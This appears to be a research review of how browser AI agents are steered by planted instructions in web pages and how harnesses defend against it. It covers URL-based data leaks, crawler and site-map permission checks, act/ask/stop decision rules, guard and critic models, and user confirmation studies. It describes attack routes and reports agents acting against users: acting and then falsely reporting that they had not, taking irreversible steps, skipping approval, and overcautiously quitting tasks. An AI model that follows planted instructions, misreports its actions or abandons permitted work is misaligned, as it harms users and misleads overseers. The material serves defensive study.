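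To test the blocking, Meng and colleagues wrote scripts for all 12 of the attacker's goals in WASP's GitLab tasks, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker's login key. As in the MicroNet tests, the scripts acted as if the attacker had already taken control of the assistant. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) cites a similar finding about AI agents that use software tools. Researchers submitted the same action with broad and with narrow credentials, and whether it went through depended on the credentials.

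All 12 GitLab goals required an action that the user's task didn't need, so the test shows that the blocking works but doesn't measure what an attacker could do with permitted actions. Meng and colleagues left out WASP's forum attacks because they mostly misuse comments, which the user's task also allows, and ceLLMate doesn't check what a comment contains. It also wouldn't stop a false review from leading to the purchase of the £79 pair, since the order is within the user's limit.

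The protection also depends on choosing the right rules. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each chose exactly the right set for at least 94% of tasks in every category tested. They were less reliable when a rule needed a value, such as a maximum price or a quantity. On 32 shopping tasks of this kind, Claude Opus 4.5 got the rules and values right in 31, GPT-5.1 in 27 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26. The user can correct a wrong price limit before the task starts if she notices it.

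Checking requests made page loading 7% to 15% slower, depending on the size of the site map. This hardly matters when the model takes several seconds to choose each action. Writing the site maps is a bigger burden. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 of GitLab's functions, and developers have to update a map whenever a change to the site affects it. Where a map is incomplete or wrong, the user has only the protection she had without ceLLMate. Some sites also exchange data through a connection that stays open instead of separate requests, and ceLLMate doesn't check that traffic.

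Users also have to name a site in their request. A request to buy a coffee maker on Amazon works, but the same request without "on Amazon" gets no permissions. The earbuds user would have to pick a shop first, so she couldn't ask the assistant to find the cheapest one.

### Private data in a web address

An assistant can leak private data just by opening a link, without filling in a form or pressing a button. When a browser loads a page or an image, it sends the full URL to the site, and sites commonly log the URLs that visitors request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how attackers exploit this. An attacker plants an instruction that makes the assistant load a URL containing something private, such as the user's email address, and then reads it in the site's log. If the URL belongs to an image or a link preview, the user may not notice anything.

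Attackers have had this option since chatbots were first able to display images from the web. The security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that he reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft fixed it in Bing Chat that May by blocking images in general. OpenAI added a first check in December 2023, but Rehberger found ways around it, and for a time the check was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps.

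OpenAI gives two reasons why letting the assistant load links only from well-known sites isn't enough. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link to a trusted site can still send the data in its address to an attacker. A strict list would also block or trigger warnings for many harmless links, and users who see constant warnings learn to click through them.

OpenAI's rule, published in January 2026, therefore depends on the exact address. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that collects public web pages as a search engine does, without access to users' conversations or accounts. If the crawler has already recorded an address, ChatGPT may load it automatically. If not, the harness tells the model to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from her conversation. An address that an attacker has just filled with the user's private data will almost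 certainly be new to the crawler, whichever site it starts from.

This rule would stop a hostile review from making the assistant silently open a link that contains the user's home address, but not from making it post that address in a reply, because the rule covers only data in the link itself. How much the rule disrupts a task depends on how many of the links are new or personal. A well-known product page will probably load without trouble. The crawler may not have visited a listing from an hour ago, a filtered search or a link to the user's own basket, so a harness that applied the rule to every step of a purchase would have to interrupt the user fairly often.

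An attacker can still learn a little from which public addresses the assistant chooses to open, even if none of them contains private data. Costa and colleagues accepted much the same gap in FIDES. Rehberger suggests on Embrace The Red that it could be reduced by storing each page for a few minutes, or by stopping the assistant from visiting the same address twice in a session. Storing pages would suit a shopper better, because comparing earbuds often means going back to a product page, although a stored price could be slightly out of date. Rehberger still considers OpenAI's rule a significant improvement, but he also sees a risk that some OpenAI developers will forget to apply it in new features.

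Anthropic closed a similar leak with a blunter rule. In July 2026, Willison described an attack in which researchers used Claude's web-fetching tool to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which had apparently already found the problem, stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches. Under that rule, a shopping assistant could read a list of the best earbuds but couldn't follow its links to the product pages.

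### Broader limits

Users and companies can also restrict an assistant without site maps, gates or crawlers. The table applies five such limits to the earbuds purchase.

| Limit | What a hostile review can no longer achieve | What the user has to do herself or give up |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing while logged out | Use her saved card, reply in her name or read her email | Log in and pay |
| A separate browser profile, logged in only to the shop | Reach her email, messages or other accounts | Copy over a login code the shop sends by email |
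| Permission for the shop's site only | Send the assistant to any other site | Compare prices and check claims elsewhere |
| A block on banking sites | Act in her bank account | Approve the payment, if her bank asks for this on its own site |
| OpenAI's Lockdown Mode | Send her data out through live browsing | See current prices, and make the whole purchase |

Under any of these limits, a false review can still change which pair the assistant recommends.

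Logged-out browsing removes most of the authority an attacker could misuse, though the assistant can still leak whatever the user included in her request. Atlas offered it as a setting for agent mode. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the choice persisted, so a user who logged in for one purchase would have stayed logged in for later tasks unless she switched back.

A separate profile has its own cookies and saved passwords, so the assistant can use only the accounts the user logs in to there. For buying earbuds, this is probably the best of the five, since the assistant can still pay. It would have prevented the Comet attack that went through Gmail and the Atlas attack that went through WhatsApp, because both relied on a second account in the same browser. It doesn't prevent harm within the shop, such as a changed delivery address or a public reply.

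Site permissions can also restrict the type of request. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, has a setting that lists the domains it may contact and the HTTP methods it may use. HTTP methods distinguish requests that fetch a page from those that submit something. If a browser assistant could only fetch pages, it could compare earbuds but generally couldn't order them. It could still leak data in a web address if the attacker controlled a page on a permitted site, so this setting works better alongside a check like OpenAI's.

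Berschadski describes a version of Chrome for companies in which the assistant can't access or export anything the employee couldn't. This prevents the assistant from gaining new powers, but it wouldn't restrict the hostile review, which relies on powers the user already has.

Blocking categories of site is simple to enforce. Anthropic prevents Claude in Chrome from opening sensitive sites such as banks, while Google's assistant asks the user before opening them. Both rules depend on listing the right sites. An online shop that has saved the user's card wouldn't normally be listed, even though an attacker could spend the user's money there.

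Lockdown Mode is the strictest of the five. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of pages in this mode, so no request leaves OpenAI's network for a site an attacker might control. The setting also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, as well as shopping assistants on personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. ChatGPT could still discuss earbuds using stored reviews, but the prices might be old and an instruction planted in a review could distort its answer.

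Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approves of Lockdown Mode's design because it is enforced by fixed rules rather than by an AI model that an attacker could persuade. In Willison's account, data theft requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send the data out, and Lockdown Mode targets the third. Willison adds that the mode's existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker. OpenAI intends the mode for people who handle sensitive data and considers it unnecessary for most users.

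Organisations can leave some connected apps running in Lockdown Mode, and OpenAI advises them to consider who would see the result of each action. Letting ChatGPT read from a trusted app is less risky than letting it write to one, because an attacker might see what it writes. OpenAI recommends against allowing write actions unless the organisation can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result.

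On a personal account, the user can turn Lockdown Mode off just for the chat where she buys the earbuds. But Lockdown Mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, so private details from her protected chats may be available in the unprotected one. She would be safer turning memory off before she shops.

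## Choosing whether to act, ask or stop

Even with limits on sites and links, the assistant can do whatever the task needs, and those actions can go wrong. After reading reviews on the earbuds page, it may propose buying a pair that it chose because of a review written to manipulate it. The harness can allow the purchase, ask the user first, or stop without completing it. The best option depends on how likely it is that someone has steered the action and how much harm a mistake would do.

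### Comparing the three options

A simple rule illustrates the choice. Let p be the chance that someone has steered the proposed action against the user. If the action is sound, she gains B, and if it was steered, she loses L. A question costs her c in time and attention. She catches a bad request with probability d, and the rule assumes that she approves every sound one. On average, the three options are worth

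act: (1 − p)B − pL

ask: (1 − p)B − p(1 − d)L − c

stop: 0

Comparing them in pairs gives three conditions:

- Asking beats acting when p > c/(dL).
- Acting beats stopping when p < B/(B + L).
- Asking beats stopping when (1 − p)B > p(1 − d)L + c.

Suppose a sound purchase saves the user time worth £5, a steered one costs her £500 for goods she can't return, and a question costs her £0.50. The table shows the best option for each range of p.

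| Chance that she catches a bad request (d) | Act | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Below 0.1% | 0.1% to 90% | Above 90% |
| 50% | Below 0.2% | 0.2% to about 1.8% | Above about 1.8% |
| 20% | Below 0.5% | 0.5% to about 1.1% | Above about 1.1% |
| 10% | Below about 1% | Never | Above about 1% |

If p is 1%, asking is better than acting even when she catches only half of bad requests. Asking gains £1.95 on average, while acting loses £0.05.

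If the user catches only a tenth of bad requests, asking is never the best choice. It beats acting only when p is above 1%, and at that level stopping is better than both. Asking is the best option at some level of risk only if d is greater than c(B + L)/(BL), which is 10.1% here. When L is much larger than B, this threshold is close to c/B, so raising the possible loss hardly changes it. If the user rarely notices bad requests, a larger possible loss is therefore a reason to stop at a lower p rather than ask.

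The numbers also differ between attacks. If a false review makes her buy the £79 earbuds instead of an equally good £60 pair, L is only £19. Such requests look ordinary, so she may catch very few of them. With d at 10%, the assistant should act if p is below about 21% and stop if it is higher. Asking is again never the best choice.

Real users also reject some requests they should approve. They may pay less attention after many questions, so c and d can change during a task. The value of asking depends heavily on d, which researchers can measure only by testing what people catch.

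### The reject option

Acting or stopping under uncertainty is an old problem in pattern recognition. A program that reads handwritten digits can name a digit or decline to answer when the writing is unclear. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for declining. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and r for declining. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives Chow's rule as declining when the probability of the most likely answer is at most 1 − r. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds that the penalty for declining must fall between those for a right and a wrong answer.

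The condition for acting instead of stopping is a case of Chow's rule. Compared with a sound purchase, stopping costs the user B, and a steered purchase costs her B + L. Dividing both by B + L makes the cost of an error 1 and the cost of stopping B/(B + L). Under Chow's rule, the assistant should stop when p is at least B/(B + L), the same threshold as before. With a £5 benefit and a £500 loss, the assistant has to be about 99% sure that an action is sound before taking it.

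Chow's rule fits asking less well, because it assigns declining a fixed loss whatever happens next. If the user approves half of the bad requests, asking adds a further loss that depends on p.

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trace their own three-way choice back to the reject option. They trained a small guard model to review each action that an AI agent proposes on business services such as email, file sharing and ticketing. The guard gives a probability to each of three decisions: execute, ask and refuse. If "refuse" is at least as likely as each of the others, the action doesn't go ahead. Otherwise the system computes

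q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and executes the action if q is at least a chosen threshold. A hospital could set the threshold high and a personal notepad could set it low, using the same model.

This choice is hard for general models. The best ones, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made the right decision on about 70% to 73% of 1,436 test steps. Many models erred mostly in one direction. For example, DeepSeek-V3 asked on only 3.7% of the steps it should have executed, but executed more than 57% of the steps where it should have asked.

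### An attacker can lower the estimate

To use the rule, the harness needs a value for p. Chow assumed that the relevant probabilities were available, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that they usually aren't. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors.

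In the earbuds example, the assistant should act at 0.1%, ask at 1% and stop at 2%, so a small error in the estimate can change the decision. Models' estimates of their own reliability are far too rough to separate these cases. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had models state their confidence at each step of shopping, household and website tasks. GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on every set of tasks, with an average gap of 24 to 66 percentage points. Matsnev measured confidence that the task would succeed, not that nobody had interfered with it, but there is little reason to expect models to estimate interference better, since it is rarer and better hidden.

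More data can reduce errors that aren't caused by an attacker. *SafeGround* (2026) uses data this way for a narrower problem, finding the right place to click on a screen. It measures the model's uncertainty on known examples, then sets a threshold above which a stronger model takes over. The method comes with a statistical guarantee, but such guarantees generally assume that new cases resemble the examples used to set the threshold, and an attacker can create cases that don't.

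The main objection to acting on estimated risk is that the attacker can influence the estimate. If a model estimates p by reading the page, the person who wrote the hostile review also wrote part of the evidence. A convincing review can make the model estimate p as close to 0 when it is really close to 1. The guard that Chen, Hu and Wang trained has this weakness too, because its input includes the results of earlier actions, which can contain strangers' text. Its refusals depend on the same model's judgement, so they don't guarantee a minimum level of protection either.

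Estimating p from the average risk across pages, instead of from the page itself, doesn't solve the problem. If 1 page in 10,000 is hostile, p is at most about 0.01%, and the rule lets the assistant make every purchase without asking. Attackers would then have more reason to target shopping assistants, and the average risk would rise.

### Fixing permissions in advance

A worst-case policy, such as the one SPIDES uses, assumes that any untrusted text the assistant has read may have steered it, so it doesn't need an estimate of p. It sets permissions using facts that the text can't change: the type of action, whether the user can reverse it, and whose text may have influenced it.

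Taken literally, the worst case is p = 1, so the harness would have to stop every action that could cause a loss, including all purchases. Under a workable policy, the harness allows actions whose possible losses the user can bear, asks her about those with larger losses that she can judge, and blocks the rest. Asking is useful because she knows things that no page can alter, such as whether she meant to send anyone her address.

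*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that the organisation running an AI agent should decide which actions are high-impact and tie that decision to particular tools. If the model decides from the wording of a request, it may misjudge the action, or an attacker may convince it that a risky action is routine. Where to require approval is also often a legal or commercial question that a model has no authority to settle.

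Estimates of risk can still add restrictions on top of these fixed permissions, as when a classifier flags a page.

### Sorting actions into tiers

Designers who set permissions by type of action first have to classify the actions. In *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 websites using three tiers. The last column of the table gives one possible policy for an assistant that has read text written by strangers.

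| Tier | Effect | Examples | Possible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Trivial, and the user can undo it at once | Searching a site, typing a review without submitting it | Act |
| Low risk | Minor, reversible, and affects only the user | Adding an item to the basket, changing the language | Act and keep a record |
| High risk | Significant or irreversible, or may affect other people | Posting a review, sending an email, deleting an account | Ask or stop |

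Models are unreliable at assigning these tiers. Zheng and colleagues found that leading models of the time recognised fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Training a small model on the labels raised its score from 20% to 76%, which still leaves about one high-risk action in four unchecked. They point out that even a score of 95% would miss one in 20. A list written for a particular site, like ceLLMate's site maps, is therefore safer where one exists. On other sites, the harness can treat any action it doesn't recognise as high-risk, though the assistant will then ask more questions.

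Reversibility is also an incomplete test. *WebOperator* (2025) describes an assistant that separates "safe" actions, which change only the temporary state of a page, from "destructive" ones, which change something lasting, such as data on the site's server. The assistant treats opening another page as safe because it can go back. But opening a link can send the user's address to an attacker, and going back doesn't retrieve it. Typing can also leak information, because a script on the page can read text before anyone submits it. Tiers must therefore also depend on whether an action could reveal private information to someone new.

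### Making mistakes cheaper

The harness can't control p, but it can often reduce L, for example by having the assistant do all its reading before it changes anything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) separates tools that look things up or verify them from tools that change something. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. Some models cancelled the flight before finding that no suitable replacement existed, which left the user without a flight. Likewise, if the user wants to replace an earbuds order with a cheaper one, her assistant should check that the cheaper pair is in stock before it cancels the original order. Reading first exposes the assistant to more untrusted text before it acts, so it works best when the harness also enforces fixed permissions.

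The assistant can draft an email or fill a shopping basket and leave the user to send the email or pay. According to Parker, Chrome's assistant sometimes asks the user to complete a sensitive step herself. A draft shows her the exact words and recipient, which a short request for permission might leave out. Drafting offers less protection on sites that save or transmit text as the assistant types.

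If the harness caps total spending at £80, a steered purchase can cost at most £80 instead of £500. If the user catches half of bad requests, the assistant can then act without asking until p reaches 1.25%, up from 0.2%, and needs to stop only above 10%, up from 1.8%. She gets fewer questions and more finished purchases. The cap has to cover the whole task or a set period, not each order separately.

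Undo periods also reduce L, but only if someone notices the mistake in time. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of moving a file to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, instead of deleting it permanently. If the user reverses half of all bad actions within the period, the expected loss halves. An undo period doesn't help once an attacker has read the user's card number.

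Models don't reliably adjust their behaviour to these differences. Pochampally gave ten models pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in only one respect. Making an action irreversible reduced how often the models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Whether other people would see the result had almost no effect on most of them. Some pairs accidentally differed in other ways, so these effect sizes are approximate. Still, a harness can't rely on the model to be more careful before it posts something in public.

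### A critic that does not see the page

Chrome adds a separate judgement of each action. Parker describes the User Alignment Critic, a model that Google built with Gemini and that Google Cloud presents as a gatekeeper for Chrome's auto browse feature. It works in these steps:

1. The main model reads the page and proposes an action.
2. The critic receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content.
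3. It judges whether the action serves the user's stated goal, and approves or vetoes it.
4. After a veto, it gives the main model feedback for a new plan.
5. If the plans keep failing, the main model can hand control back to the user.

Suppose the hostile review causes the main model to propose posting the user's address in a reply. The critic's input doesn't include the review, so the attacker's text can't influence it directly. The critic only has to check whether posting an address is part of buying earbuds, and it should veto the action.

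Without that context, the critic can also overlook problems. If a false review leads the main model to choose the £79 earbuds, adding them to the basket still fits the user's request. A checkout step also looks right if the critic doesn't know the shop has added a warranty. An attack like WebTrap, which presents the attacker's task as part of the user's, might produce steps that each seem reasonable.

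How well the critic works depends heavily on what the metadata contains, which Parker doesn't specify. If it includes button labels, an attacker could mislead the critic by labelling a button "Continue to delivery". If it doesn't, the critic may be unable to tell the basket button from an advert. Any explanation from the main model could also repeat the attacker's reasoning. The critic can also veto a legitimate move to a payment company's site because the address looks unrelated to earbuds. Parker gives no figures for how often the critic wrongly approves or vetoes an action.

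Handing control back to the user limits how many chances an attacker gets. Suppose the critic misses 5% of steered actions, and the hostile review keeps the main model proposing new ones. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten proposals gets through is about 40%. If the assistant must hand back control after two rejections, the chance falls to about 10%. The limit is more important because the critic gives feedback, which a main model still influenced by the review can use to write a proposal that passes.

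### Telling the model when to stop

Developers can also instruct the main model to stop when it is unsure. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, such as making payments and operating smart locks. The users' requests were harmless but left out important details. A prompt that listed situations in which the model must quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. A prompt that only allowed the model to quit raised safety by 0.17.

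Results varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. GPT-5 quit 12%, and its score rose from 1.78 to 2.11. Llama 3.1 8B never quit. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85. Bonagiri and colleagues think helpfulness fell little overall because the models mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly. But every task was designed to be risky, so the results don't show how often the same prompt would make an assistant abandon an ordinary purchase.

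AgentAbstain tests whether a model can tell when to act and when to hold back. It has 263 pairs of tasks, and in each pair, one task contains a single detail that makes it wrong to go ahead. A model has to complete one task and hold back on the other, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but held back in only 59.1% of those that didn't. They were no more careful when a task involved changing something than when it only involved writing a report.

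Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28% of pairs correct. An assistant faces this problem when, for example, a review and the manufacturer's site disagree about which earbuds are on sale. In 74% of the failures where a problem emerged partway through a task, the warning sign was already in a tool's output, and the model went ahead anyway. In 2.6% of the runs where it should have held back, the model acted and then reported that it hadn't.

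*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) found a similar tendency in assistants that operate a screen. They often carried on when the user's instructions contradicted each other or didn't match what was on the screen. They became considerably better at recognising such cases when they were made to check whether the task was possible before acting, and steered towards stopping if it wasn't.

Asking a model what it would do is a poor way to predict its behavior. Pochampally gave models 48 scenarios, both as questions about a proposed action and as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out the tasks than when answering the questions, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Rephrasing the question also changed how often a model chose to act, by up to 52.5 percentage points. A developer who relies on such questions could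 easily overestimate how cautious an assistant will be in use.

### Enforcing the pause in software

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared instructions in the prompt with a checkpoint that runs before each action. The checkpoint first confirms that the action has all the information it needs, then checks the current state of the system. Finally, a separate guard model uses the conversation, without the main model's reasoning, to determine whether the user has authorised this particular action. When the checkpoint blocks an action, it records what is missing, and the agent can ask for it, make one limited check, or hand the task to a person.

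Seven models attempted simulated personnel and computer administration tasks. In 120 scenarios, the agent lacked information, confirmation or authority, and in 24 matching scenarios it had everything it needed. Each cell gives the share of hazardous actions blocked, then the share of authorised tasks completed.

| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
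| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

With the policy in its prompt, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 tasks the user had explicitly approved. Compared with the prompt, the checkpoint blocked more hazardous actions with every model, and only one of the seven, Llama, completed fewer approved tasks. These results support enforcing the pause outside the main model. They don't show how well the checkpoint resists attack, because the hazards came from missing details and approvals, not planted instructions.

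### Asking for missing details

An assistant sometimes needs to ask for information rather than permission. If a user asks for "earbuds under £80" without mentioning that she needs a wired pair, asking her at the start works better than having her approve the final basket. Asking before the assistant reads any reviews is also more secure, because text written by strangers can't have influenced the question.

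Matsnev tested whether models notice such gaps, using 100 tasks in a simulated shop and removing details such as colour from half of the requests. At each step, the model rated how incomplete the request was from 0 to 1, and had to ask a question when the rating reached 0.5. GLM-4.7 asked questions in response to 83% of the incomplete requests, and 69% of its questions were warranted. GPT-5.1 did so for only 11%, and 27% of its questions were warranted. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 hardly helped GPT-5.1, so the problem lay in its ratings.

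Estimating uncertainty also took effort away from the task. Across all the models and tests, success averaged 28.6% when the model gave only a confidence score and 27.0% when it also rated the request and kept a record of its earlier ratings. The drop was larger on some web tasks, including those on REAL, a set of simulated websites, where success fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev found that in failed runs the model often deliberated at length about whether the request was complete and very little about what to do next.

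### Correcting the page before acting

Sometimes the proposed action is right but the page needs to be corrected first. If the shop has added a £15 warranty to the basket, the assistant can remove it and then check out, rather than pay for it, ask about it or abandon the purchase. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) presents a defence called Veer that does this.

Veer works out what the user has authorised from her request alone, so nothing on the page can extend that authorisation. Before each action, it predicts the result given the current basket, ticked boxes and settings. If the result would include something she didn't authorise, Veer plans clicks to correct it without losing the rest of the assistant's progress. It checks the page after every click and makes a new plan if something unexpected happens.

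Yang and colleagues tested Veer on two collections of deceptive designs. TrickyArena includes shopping, news, streaming and health sites. The table gives the TrickyArena results for pages with one deceptive design. WebDecept has 315 combinations of shopping tasks and deceptive scenarios. VIGIL is an existing, more cautious defence.

| Defence | TrickyArena: design succeeded | TrickyArena: task completed safely | WebDecept: design succeeded | WebDecept: task completed safely |
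|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 60.2% | 37.5% | 28.6% |
| VIGIL | 15.9% | 59.1% | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| Veer | 4.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 41.0% |

On WebDecept, VIGIL prevented most of the deception, largely by blocking purchases, and it finished only 10.2% of tasks, safely or not. Veer did much better at both preventing deception and finishing tasks, which suggests that an assistant can often avoid a deceptive design without giving up the task. But Veer has to read the page to predict what an action will do, and Yang and colleagues did not test it against planted instructions.

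Some pages also can't be corrected. In 90 of the WebDecept combinations, the site redirected the assistant or changed the price, and the test specified no safe way to finish. If a shop raises the price of the earbuds above £80 at the checkout, the assistant can only ask the user or stop.

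## What user confirmation achieves

User confirmation helps only if the prompt appears before the harm occurs and the user notices what is wrong with the proposed action. Products differ in when they show these prompts. Recent studies suggest that people approve many bad requests, especially when prompts are frequent and few are dangerous.

### When current products pause

Before Chrome's assistant opens a banking or medical site, ordinary code checks the address against a fixed list and asks the user for permission. The assistant also asks before Google Password Manager signs the user in, and the model has no direct access to stored passwords. Confirmation is less certain for purchases, payments and messages. Parker wrote in December 2025 that the assistant "will try to pause" before these, apparently because a classifier has to recognise that a click will buy or send something.

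According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the Atlas assistant asks for confirmation before consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email, and users should check the action and any information it shares. Operator, an earlier OpenAI assistant, had a "watch mode", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as requiring the user to actively supervise the assistant on sensitive sites such as email.

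These promises leave gaps. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions or to approve or deny actions, and the assistant opened Gmail freely. This doesn't strictly contradict OpenAI's rule, since reading email is neither a purchase nor a sent message, but an assistant that has read the inbox could leak what it read. OpenAI discontinued Atlas in August, and its replacement may behave differently.

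Claude's browser extension offers three modes, which Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* sets out:

| Mode | Before each action |
|---|---|
| Manually approve | Claude asks, and the user can allow that action, allow everything on the site, or refuse |
| Automatically approve | A model checks the action, and Claude looks for another route or asks the user if the check blocks it |
| Skip all approvals | Nothing checks the action |

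Automatic approval is the default in the newer version of the extension's side panel. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps for new sessions on individual and team plans. In every mode, the guide requires Claude to get the user's permission before entering potentially sensitive information, granting an authorisation or changing permission settings. It also bars Claude from making purchases, so the user who wanted earbuds would have to pay for them herself.

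Permission to do everything on the shop's site could let the assistant press the reply button as well as the basket button. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) proposes narrower permissions, in which "Always Allow" applies only within a stated boundary, such as one resource. Of the 16 people in its user study, 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. A shopper who clicks without reading would do less damage if the button allowed only basket changes at one shop.

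A setting's name can also mislead users. Michael and Roesner set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking, apparently because a model had approved the action. They found no way to turn this behaviour off without removing Claude's access to the tool.

### What a request has to show

A confirmation request such as "Continue with your order?" gives the user almost nothing to check. A useful request would show the shop's exact web address, every item in the basket, the total, the card and the delivery address, next to the user's original instruction, such as "earbuds under £80". For a message, it would show the full text and the recipient. The user could then spot an added warranty or a stranger's address.

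The harness has to generate this request itself and display it outside the page, because a hostile page can imitate a dialog box, and a model that has read the hostile review may describe posting her address as "confirming delivery details". The harness still has to take some values, such as the total, from the page. That is fine at an honest shop, but at a counterfeit one the harness can verify only the site's address and what the assistant typed.

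Even an exact confirmation request can leave out what the user needs to know to spot a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

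Their approval screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a record that the agent can't edit. It then states the combined effect in one sentence, with links to the events behind it. If the details change after she approves, the system checks again. To know what went into a file z′, the software gives it the history L of everything the agent read while making it:

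L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k).

This overstates what the file contains, but it never silently drops a sensitive source. SPIDES combines its labels on the same principle.

Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
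|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The benefit of organising those facts is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Organising the facts also didn't help when the evidence ran through several intermediate steps. With the best screen, people still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests and took twice as long as with the worst.

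Poor confirmation requests also contribute to real accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviews 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do. In 80, the user had switched to approving everything automatically.

### How often people notice a problem

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the closest test to supervised browsing in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They gave 22 people 16 tasks on websites with deceptive designs. Each person did half the tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing the other half, with the option of stopping it.

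Supervision helped with some designs. People avoided harmful default settings in 80.0% of tasks when supervising Operator and 33.3% when working alone. By a count of the published rates, avoidance rose for ten of the 16 designs, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. But each rate rests on only about 11 people, and some of the gain may come from Operator rather than from supervision, since Tang and colleagues chose it as the most resistant assistant they had tested. People also avoided designs by ending the task whenever Operator did something unexpected, which is safe but leaves the work unfinished.

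Watching the assistant narrowed people's attention. Several considered only the product Operator had picked, and 13 of the 22 had to guess why the assistant chose it. A shopper in that position would be unlikely to notice that a £60 pair was just as good.

People sometimes also trust the assistant's account over the page itself. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use an assistant that controls a browser. One participant ordering a pizza added garlic puffs and fries, then believed the assistant's log, which showed three items in the basket when there were only two. In a task to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer that the participant hadn't corrected.

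In a later study with another 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried a display that listed the task's requirements and the assistant's assumptions. People found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the assistant was right.

High confidence is a poor sign of careful checking in programming too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people review code from an AI agent. Some of the code contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't reveal. People fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

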